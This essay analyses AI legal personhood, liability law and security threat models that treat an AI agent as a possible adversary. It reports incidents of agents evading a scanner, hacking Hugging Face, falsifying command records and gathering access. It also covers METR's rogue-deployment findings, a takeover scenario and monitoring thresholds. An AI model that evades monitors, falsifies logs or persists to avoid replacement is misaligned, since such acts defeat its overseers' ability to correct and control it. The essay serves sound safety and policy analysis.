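| Idaho, 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Who pays when AI causes harm |
| North Dakota, 2023 | The state code's definition of a "person" excludes AI | An organisation is still a person, even if AI runs it |
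| Utah, 2024 | Government bodies may not "grant legal personhood to" AI or recognise it as having any | AI can still manage a company that is a person |
| Kentucky bill, September 2026 | AI is not a person, and using it is no shield from criminal liability | Crimes that nobody used the AI to commit |

The three laws also cover animals and inanimate objects, so they are not a detailed response to AI agents. They block Powell's proposal and anything like the European Parliament's "electronic persons". They probably do not block an A-corp, in which the legal person is the company.

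The Kentucky bill deals more directly with responsibility. Its sponsor is Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes its aim as stopping people from avoiding criminal responsibility on the grounds that they used AI to carry out a crime. That would prevent a fraudster from escaping responsibility by blaming his chatbot. It would help less against a developer whose agent committed fraud to complete a lawful task, because the developer did not use the agent for fraud.

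### Why a company may be a poor model for AI

The law can treat a company, such as Aron Salomon's boot business, as a legal person, and it could do the same for an AI system. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, agrees that most legal systems could do this, but argues that none has to and that all should refrain for now.

Chesterman's first reason against AI personhood is that a company is a collection of people to whom a court can trace its decisions, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose behaviour even its makers may not understand. His second is that personhood could shield the people who should be accountable. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Existing law avoids this by treating software as an extension of its user. Chesterman compares it to a pen, because a writer is bound even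 by a slip of the pen.

The objection that a car has no money to pay damages is strong, but it applies only if the law lets the car replace its manufacturer as defendant. A legislature could require the car to have funds or insurance and also keep the manufacturer liable. Chesterman himself would allow special corporate structures for AI if any limit on liability were transparent and subject to the usual rules. The claim about tracing decisions is weaker, because List and Pettit's example of a board bound by its earlier votes shows that a company can do what most of its directors oppose. Still, those directors could have voted differently, and a court can question them.

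Hoel and Aguirre worry more about the rights that come with personhood than about the debts. Rights limit how much others can control the holder, so giving AI systems rights means losing some control over those systems. Hoel (2026), *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that companies have accumulated many rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI system running a company would inherit them all. AI systems are also easier than companies to mistake for people, and they can argue for their own rights. They can be copied too, and if each copy had a vote, humans would soon be a minority.

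"Inherit" is too strong a word, because a chief executive does not acquire a company's rights by running it, and under Delaware's draft the owner could close the company at any time. But an AI manager whose owner never intervened could use those rights almost as if they were its own. The history of corporate rights also gives some support to the fear that granting one right will lead to others. American companies owe part of their constitutional protection to a court reporter's headnote in *Santa Clara*, which the Supreme Court later treated as a ruling. But companies have been legal persons for centuries and still cannot vote, so one right does not inevitably lead to all the others.

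Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems, that developers register them, and that courts be able to read the systems' decisions. A state could adopt all three recommendations without choosing a theory of personhood.

### Persons the law creates and persons it recognises

Alexander and colleagues are less settled about personhood. They distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings. The law creates fictional persons and can dissolve them when they stop being useful. It recognises non-fictional persons, who exist whether or not they are registered, and the state cannot simply withdraw their basic rights.

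On this account, no AI system can literally be a company, any more than a river can. When the law gives a river legal standing, the legal person is an organisation in which humans act on the river's behalf. A company associated with an AI system would likewise depend on people to supply its will, which is a problem for Bayern's company without members. The account is also a reply to the fear that corporate rights for AI systems would lead to human ones, because the two kinds of personhood have different sources and no legal process turns one into the other. Legislators could still grant AI systems human rights for political reasons, even if those rights did not follow from corporate ones.

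Alexander and colleagues think that treating AI systems as legal objects was adequate for the systems of 2025, but they doubt it will be for future systems that closely resemble people. Humans might try to marry such systems or leave them an inheritance, and judges might have to make so many exceptions that the law became incoherent. They tentatively favour recognising a few advanced systems as non-fictional persons. They expect categories that mix person and object status to fail, citing slavery, under which the law treated human beings as persons for some purposes and property for others.

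Gervais and Nay's framework treats an AI system as having intentions but no rights, so it may look like another mixed category. They answer that the law attributes the conduct through the machine to a person. The slave codes could punish a slave for a crime while denying him the protections of a person, whereas any fine under Gervais and Nay's approach would fall on the developer, the deployer or the user. That answer is convincing as long as one of them exists and can pay. It does not address inheritance or marriage, but courts can deny both to AI systems without obvious confusion, as they do to pets.

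### When nobody could have prevented the harm

The objection to holding humans answerable is more serious when no human could have prevented what the AI did. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing law is not equipped for human-level systems that pursue goals their makers do not want. They would give such systems basic rights to own property and make contracts, so that the systems would have something to lose by fighting humans. They also helped design the A-corp, which is meant to create a similar incentive.

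Even if nobody could have stopped an AI system's act at the time, somebody may have been able to avoid it earlier by not deploying the system. Blycha and colleagues add that a defendant generally needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Several published cases describe agents exceeding their instructions, so a company cannot easily claim that such behaviour is unforeseeable.

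Strict liability, which requires a defendant to pay even if it was careful, gives companies a reason to make that earlier decision well. Suppose an agent earns a firm $50,000 a year, with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $8 million in harm that no precaution would prevent. The expected harm is $80,000 a year, so society would be better off without the agent. A firm that is liable only for carelessness will use it anyway, but a strictly liable firm will not if it can pay the full $8 million. If the firm has only $2 million to lose, its expected payment falls to $20,000 and the agent becomes profitable again. Compulsory insurance would correct this, because an insurer would charge at least $80,000.

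Gervais and Nay would consider compulsory insurance, shared compensation funds or liability for the whole enterprise. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage firms from using agents at all if the firms have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. Both could be right about different agents. If the expected harm in the example were $10,000 instead of $80,000, the firm should use the agent, but it would do so only if it could buy insurance at a reasonable price.

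These laws and doctrines don't give the AI agent itself a reason to behave well. Salib and Goldstein's proposal becomes more useful if AI systems develop lasting goals that money can serve, and if their owners can no longer restrain them. For current systems, only the people who deploy them are known to respond to financial liability.

### When the owner has died or vanished

Suppose a man leaves an AI agent selling posters online, in control of an account holding $40,000, and then dies. The agent starts taking payment for posters it never sends. Under existing law, the man's property passes to his estate, and the person who administers the estate can shut down the agent and pay claims. A human agent's authority ends when the agent learns that the principal has died. That rule does not apply directly to a program, because the *Restatement* does not count a program as an agent, but a legislature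 could write a similar rule for programs.

If the man has vanished and nobody knows who he was, a court may still be able to act against the agent's $40,000. Alexander and colleagues describe actions *in rem*, in which a court decides what happens to a thing when its owner is absent or unknown. One example is *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1828. The procedure let the court settle who should have the wine and bind everybody with a claim to it, without treating the wine as responsible for anything.

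This works only if a court can reach the money. If an ownerless agent holds the only keys to its funds and runs on computers whose owners ignore the court, its victims may get nothing. Declaring the agent a person would not help them, because a judgment against it would be just as hard to enforce.

Blycha and colleagues want to prevent ownerless agents from doing business. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an independent registry would list each AI agent as a legal object and tie it to at least one identified legal person. Machine-readable contracts and laws would set the limits of the agent's authority. Software would check each act against those limits in real time, record the result and allow someone to revoke the agent's authority.

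Under such a system, the poster seller's authority should lapse once the registry learns that the only person behind it is gone. Platforms and payment companies would then refuse to deal with the seller until somebody else took responsibility for it. This is stricter than Dean Ball's proposal, which would let a law-abiding agent trade under an identifier even if it had no owner.

An agent that has lost its legal authority may keep running. It may still have its money and passwords, and it can look for businesses that don't check the register. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the framework are one of its limits. A lapse that does stop the agent can also cause harm. If the agent were ordering medicine for a clinic, a sudden loss of authority could leave patients without it. A short grace period under a temporary custodian would reduce that danger, though it would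 also give a dishonest agent more time to move its money.

### Centres of power without legal personality

Liability law deals best with a particular harm to a particular victim. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think this focus misses much of what advanced AI does. They argue that some systems have become "de facto centers of power", and that policy should treat them as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. They consider five forms of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They propose checks and balances among the four actors, like those a constitution sets up among branches of government.

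They do not propose making AI a legal person, so their disagreement with Chesterman is narrower than it first appears. He wants the maker to remain answerable for the tool, but they think the word "tool" obscures how much a system decides when thousands of organisations rely on it.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a claim that a supplier of hiring software had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling fits the instrument view because the alleged agent was the supplier, not its program. Responsibility is harder to assign if a thousand employers use the same model and it ranks one qualified woman last every time. Each employer can defend a single rejection, and none of them decided to shut her out of the whole industry.

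Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are right that a regulator should look at the combined effect. But the screening model may have no aim beyond ranking applications as its developer trained it to, and a company's old hiring formula could have had the same effect if enough employers had copied it. A system can therefore be a centre of power and still be an instrument. A regulator could require audits, or limit how many employers rely on one model, without deciding whether the model has purposes of its own.

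## Security planning when the AI itself may be the adversary

A regulator can leave open whether an AI system has purposes of its own, but the people who give it passwords have to plan for the possibility that it does. Security staff write a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, why and how they might do it, and what needs protection. AI developers' published plans used to mostly cover outsiders who might steal or misuse an AI model. In 2026, several developers began to plan for harm that the model itself might initiate.

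### One coding agent, three threat models

Suppose a payroll company lets a coding agent work overnight. The agent's login allows it to change the company's source code, run tests, read the staff chat and release updates to customers. One morning an engineer finds that the agent has copied the password for the customer database to an outside server.

Perhaps a criminal hid an instruction in a free software library, and the agent read it and obeyed. In that case the agent is a tool the criminal misused. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) warns of this kind of danger, calling AI systems high-value targets. The company should change the password and find every other place where strangers' text can reach the agent. Once the planted text is gone, the agent can go back to work.

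Perhaps no criminal was involved, and the agent built a route through an outside server because it had orders to get the tests passing by morning and the test machine could not reach the database. It would then have exceeded its orders in pursuit of the company's own goal. OpenAI describes a similar case, in which a model working on a long task took a series of steps to get around a scanner and said so openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the result. After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused its staff's use of the model.

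An AI agent that kept a company password may have done so to go on running somewhere else after the company replaced it. In the meantime, it might fix bugs very well, because good work would earn it wider access. Its explanations and test results could be part of the deception, and another copy of the same model might help it instead of reporting it. An agent that merely exceeds its orders will probably do so in a realistic test too, but one with hostile aims has a reason to behave well in any test it recognises.

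| | Tool an attacker misuses | Agent that exceeds its orders | Principal with its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A criminal, a rival or a dishonest employee | Nobody, though the agent does the harm | The agent, perhaps with copies or other agents |
| Aims | Payroll records, ransom | The task the company set | Something nobody assigned, such as staying in operation |
| Means | Planted text or a stolen login | The agent's own login and improvised workarounds | The same login, plus hidden copies and false reports |
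| Assets at risk | Customer data and money | Whatever stands between the agent and its task, including strangers' servers | All of these, plus the logs, the password system and any computer it could run on |
| Evidence to watch for | Trouble starts when the agent reads a certain text and stops when the text is gone | Violations increase with hard tasks and deadlines, and the agent often admits them | Violations lead to the same result across unrelated tasks, and the agent hides them |

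The engineer can't tell from one copied password which column applies. She should first cancel the agent's login, which is sensible in all three cases. Then she can ask the agent to explain, as she would a colleague who had overstepped, but she should check the answer against records the agent could not have altered. Some of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face falsified records of their own commands.

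An AI developer has more to protect than the payroll company does. OpenAI's staff try out new models in their daily work before public release. At that stage a model can reach the internet and the company's chat system, source code and internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A hostile agent at the payroll company could steal money, but one at OpenAI might be able to interfere with the systems that train and monitor its successors.

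### What developers planned for in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of about a dozen companies. The security rules in those policies were meant to stop unauthorised people from getting hold of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The deployment rules were meant to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities without permission. Both sets of rules were designed for a tool that people might misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, went further for the most dangerous models, requiring safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of ability, whether or not OpenAI meant to release it.

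METR examined AI agents as possible adversaries in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to remove it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

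The companies could have dropped out of METR's exercise without a public announcement, and they could remove private details from the report. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering remarks that were neither well supported nor central to its conclusions. The report is therefore a weak guide to differences between companies, and METR avoided comparing them. These limits matter less for the main finding, because no company had an obvious interest in exaggerating it.

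OpenAI was slower to change its own rules in this way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from May, mainly covered models the company had released. It covered internal models only in some cases, where the risk came from a model evading its overseers. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inside OpenAI, and most used a model the company did not plan to release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It said it now required stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaved as intended. It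 named cheating to earn rewards, deception and unauthorised access as concerns. OpenAI had previously asked mostly whether a model was safe to release, but now it also had to ask whether it was safe to keep training one.

A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent that was practising search tasks sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During this pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally, these documents would make a full argument from evidence, like those that aviation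 and nuclear power companies make, though OpenAI concedes that AI is hard to analyse so rigorously.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, identifies a main danger at each stage of a model's life. During research, the danger is that the model breaks out. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm at that stage. When staff start using the model, OpenAI worries most about an agent sending data or secrets where they should not go. After release, it also has to deal with customers who set out to cause harm. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Outsiders now have a larger part in checking all this, since OpenAI announced on 16 November that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would begin assessments inside the company.

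Microsoft changed its advice over the same period. In March, its *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) told security chiefs to think of an AI system as a "very new, very junior person", eager to help but sometimes extremely unintelligent, which describes an agent that makes mistakes. In September the company published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, meant to guide their development from 2027 (Revell 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reported that models under the code must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Such a code would help with an agent that exceeds its orders because nobody told it where to stop, but it offers much less protection against a model with aims of its own, which might follow the rules only while someone was watching.

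In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes protections that do not depend on the model's cooperation. He recommends treating every advanced model like an employee with access to important systems. A company should assume from the start that the model is compromised and contain it. The model should not check its own work or control the evidence about what it did, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Without claiming that models are malicious, Nadella reasons that anyone capable, with enough access, can make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. His plan therefore covers all three threat models, so a company can adopt it without deciding which is right.

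Companies have long experience with insiders. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) points out that a bank doesn't let an analyst sign for the treasury account just because he is brilliant. The same precaution works well for AI. But banks also rely on the analyst's fear of losing his job or going to prison, and on there being only one of him, whereas a company may run a thousand copies of one model, all with the same flaws.

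### Whether smarter agents betray more

Nadella's argument seems to imply that a more capable model is a more dangerous insider. Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* argues that decades of economic research on disloyal agents do not support this. Hanson was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems would become good at reaching easily measured targets at the expense of what people wanted, and that some might also learn to seek influence until humans lost control altogether.

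Hanson bases his argument on agency rents, the extra that an agent earns because nobody can see everything he knows and does. An owner who hires a buyer to look for a $200 bargain has to offer him a $50 bonus because she can't watch him search. The $20 he expects to gain from the deal is his rent. If the bargain were worth $400 and the search took twice the effort, she would have to offer $100, which would double his rent to $40 and her own expected gain from $120 to $240. Hanson thinks AI will probably follow the same pattern. As agents do more for us, he expects them to take more and us to lose more to their disloyalty, but he expects us to still gain overall.

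Hanson adds that economists usually assume their agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as anyone could be, yet still find only modest rents. He asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and suspects the child would do better with clever ones.

Whether the owner gains from a more skilful buyer depends on how much the skill also helps him when he is careless. Suppose a careful search succeeded nine times in ten instead of eight. If his chance of success when careless stayed at 0.4, a $40 bonus would be enough to make him take care. His rent would fall to $16 and the owner's gain would rise to $144, as Hanson would expect. But if that chance rose to 0.6, his effort would make less difference, and the owner would need to offer a bonus of about $67. His rent would rise to $40, and her gain would be $120, the same as before he improved.

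Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same literature and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. Their main objection is that the models leave out what worries people about AI, which is that it may do something its principal never thought of. The owner knows that the buyer can only search carefully or carelessly. If he could also copy the key to her safe, and she had never thought of that, the table of bonuses would not help her. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, said that a model with such unforeseen actions would be easy to write but that its conclusion would be too obvious to interest anyone. Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal was less rational than the agent, and found only two.

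An agent may also do harm after he has earned his rent. If he saves his bonuses, buys a gun and robs the owner, she suffers a terrible loss that no model of bargain-hunting would include. Christiano worries about this kind of loss. He accepts that people may grow richer by employing AI systems, but fears what the systems could later do with the influence they gain. Agency theory can help estimate how much influence they gain, but it is much less useful for predicting what they would do with it outside the contract.

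Most of the theory also assumes that someone can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson accept this assumption for AI systems about as capable as people, and they think people would stop using systems that nobody could hold to a contract. The assumption fails if AI systems become too powerful for human institutions to punish. On this point they are closer to Hanson than their general conclusion suggests.

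Hanson puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is different, and a comment below his essay dismisses appeals to unexplored cases as "generic excuses". That is a fair warning against assuming the worst. But Hanson also says that hidden actions and easy coordination among agents make them harder to manage, and OpenAI's agents showed both in July. By his own account, agents like these should be difficult to manage, whether or not intelligence is the reason.

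Better test scores are evidence about a new model's means, in METR's terms, not its motive, so a security team should not conclude from them alone that the model is more likely to be hostile. But a more capable model can do more damage if it is hostile, so the same level of suspicion justifies more precautions.

### How close the July attack came to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks the gap between current incidents and disaster is closing fast. Writing in a personal capacity soon afterwards, she compared the attack with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, such as a single agent editing a test so that it passed. Relative to that, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was describing how far behaviour had moved, not the probability of a takeover.

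In Cotra's scenario, agents inside an AI company set up a hidden deployment and tamper with the systems meant to detect it. As the company builds better models and hands them more of its work, the hidden agents recruit those models. Eventually they control the company, at a time when governments and armies depend on its products. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by roughly the end of February 2027. She did not predict that the rest would happen by then.

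Cotra bases her case on how much changed at once in the number of agents, how well they cooperated, and how far they went to deceive the scorer. She thinks they could easily have tried to hide from people too, and that the next such group might leave less evidence.

People who disagree with Cotra think the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were only trying very hard to pass their test, and that this explains their actions without any further motive. In his interview with her, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises the related objection that he and others have described the agents too much like people.

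If this reading is right, the attack got much less than halfway to a takeover. Agents that want a test score have no reason to take over a company once the test is over, however well they cooperate. A takeover requires an aim that lasts from one model to the next and that did not come from people's scoring mistakes. Cotra's critics add that controlling a company is still far short of controlling an army.

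The critics better explain what the July agents wanted. Cotra's warning is more convincing about what a group with a lasting aim could do, because the agents had already organised, broken into systems and falsified records. The September incident offers some support to both sides. An agent got past the stronger barriers that OpenAI had been building since July, but the alarm worked, and the agent seems only to have wanted help with its exercise.

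Evidence of what agents do with access they no longer need would help settle the dispute. The strongest evidence for Cotra's view is OpenAI's finding that some agents gathered access for the group after they had stopped thinking about their own tasks.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The payroll company has to plan before this argument is settled, but it can do so without taking a side. It needs a rough idea of how likely the agent is to have hostile aims of its own and how much each precaution costs.

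Let p be the chance that the agent has such aims this year. Let L be the loss that a precaution would prevent, on average, if it does, and let C be the precaution's cost. The expected saving is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L > C, or

p > C / L.

The figures below are illustrative, except the cost of monitoring, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored. Suppose the company spends $1 million a year on computing for its agent, and a hostile agent would do $40 million of damage. Each precaution is considered separately.

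| Precaution | Cost per year | Loss prevented if the agent is hostile | Worth taking if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor everything the agent does | $200,000 | $20 million | 1% |
| Have a person approve every release | $3 million | $30 million | 10% |
| Stop using the agent | $16 million | $40 million | 40% |

A manager who sees a 5 per cent chance that the agent is hostile should pay for monitoring but not for the other two precautions. She can be right to monitor the agent even if she thinks it is very probably harmless. If a new model could do twice as much damage, and each precaution still prevented the same share of it, the probability of hostility needed to justify each precaution would halve, even if the new model was no more likely to be hostile.

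Monitoring also catches criminals who misuse the agent and agents that exceed their orders. If that saves the company $150,000 a year, only the remaining $50,000 has to be justified by the risk of hostile aims, and the threshold falls from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. This is why Nadella can recommend containment without arguing that any model is hostile. For expensive measures, such as stopping a large training run, protection against ordinary threats may offset much less of the cost, and the developer needs better evidence of the model's aims.

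### When legal standing is worth its risk

A legislature deciding whether to let people sue an AI system in its own name instead needs to know whether penalties would change what the system does.

Let q be the chance that sanctions work on the system. If they do, legal standing brings a benefit B, because the system takes more care and victims have somebody to claim from. If they don't, it causes a harm H, because the people behind the system pass their liability to something that does not respond to it. The legislature should grant standing when q × B > (1 − q) × H, which rearranges to

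q > H / (H + B).

Suppose, again for illustration, that the benefit would be $30 million a year and the harm $90 million. The chance that sanctions work would have to exceed 90 / 120, or 75 per cent. If the law kept the developer liable as well, the harm might be only $10 million, and the threshold would fall to 10 / 40, or 25 per cent. A legislature can therefore make legal standing much safer by keeping the developer liable, even if it learns nothing new about the AI system.

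The two probabilities concern different things. An agent that wants above all to keep running, and doesn't mind losing money, could have a high p and a q near zero. The payroll company should cut off its access, and the legislature should not give it legal standing. Salomon's boot company had a low p and a high q, because it had no aims of its own but its owner would have responded to a fine. Evidence of hostile aims therefore doesn't support granting legal standing, and a harmless system may still be a poor candidate for it. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly, which is a reason to keep q low for current models. The finding matters less for p, because a model could be indifferent to rewards in a writing contest and still protect its own access.

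### Blaming the machine

The precaution formula leaves out a harm of suspecting an AI system too readily. Suppose the payroll company monitors its agent as a possible adversary and also gets into the habit of blaming it whenever something goes wrong. If the agent has no hostile aims, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps with a manager who gave it too broad a login or a developer who trained it to finish tasks by any means. Nobody fixes that fault because everyone assumes the agent is to blame.

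If E is the average cost of such mistakes in a year when the agent is not hostile, monitoring is worthwhile only when p × L > C + (1 − p) × E. That gives

p > (C + E) / (L + E).

With a monitoring cost of $200,000, a preventable loss of $20 million and an E of $2 million, the threshold is 2.2 / 22, or 10 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. An easily justified precaution becomes hard to justify, entirely because of the habit of blaming the agent. The company would do better to continue monitoring without that habit.

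Developers have the most to gain from blaming the AI. A company could describe the July attack as the work of a rogue swarm, which would be mostly accurate but would draw attention away from the people who had seen warning signs and the monitors that nobody had switched on. To its credit, OpenAI traced the attack largely to its own training. Nadella writes that businesses that use AI "simply can't outsource responsibility" for what it does on their behalf, whatever the model's supplier has promised.

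A company whose written threat model lists its own agent as a possible adversary can hardly tell a court that it never imagined the agent might break into something. Some lawyers may therefore advise their clients not to write one. Courts and regulators could counter that advice by giving companies credit for a threat model they acted on, and by treating the failure to write one as carelessness.
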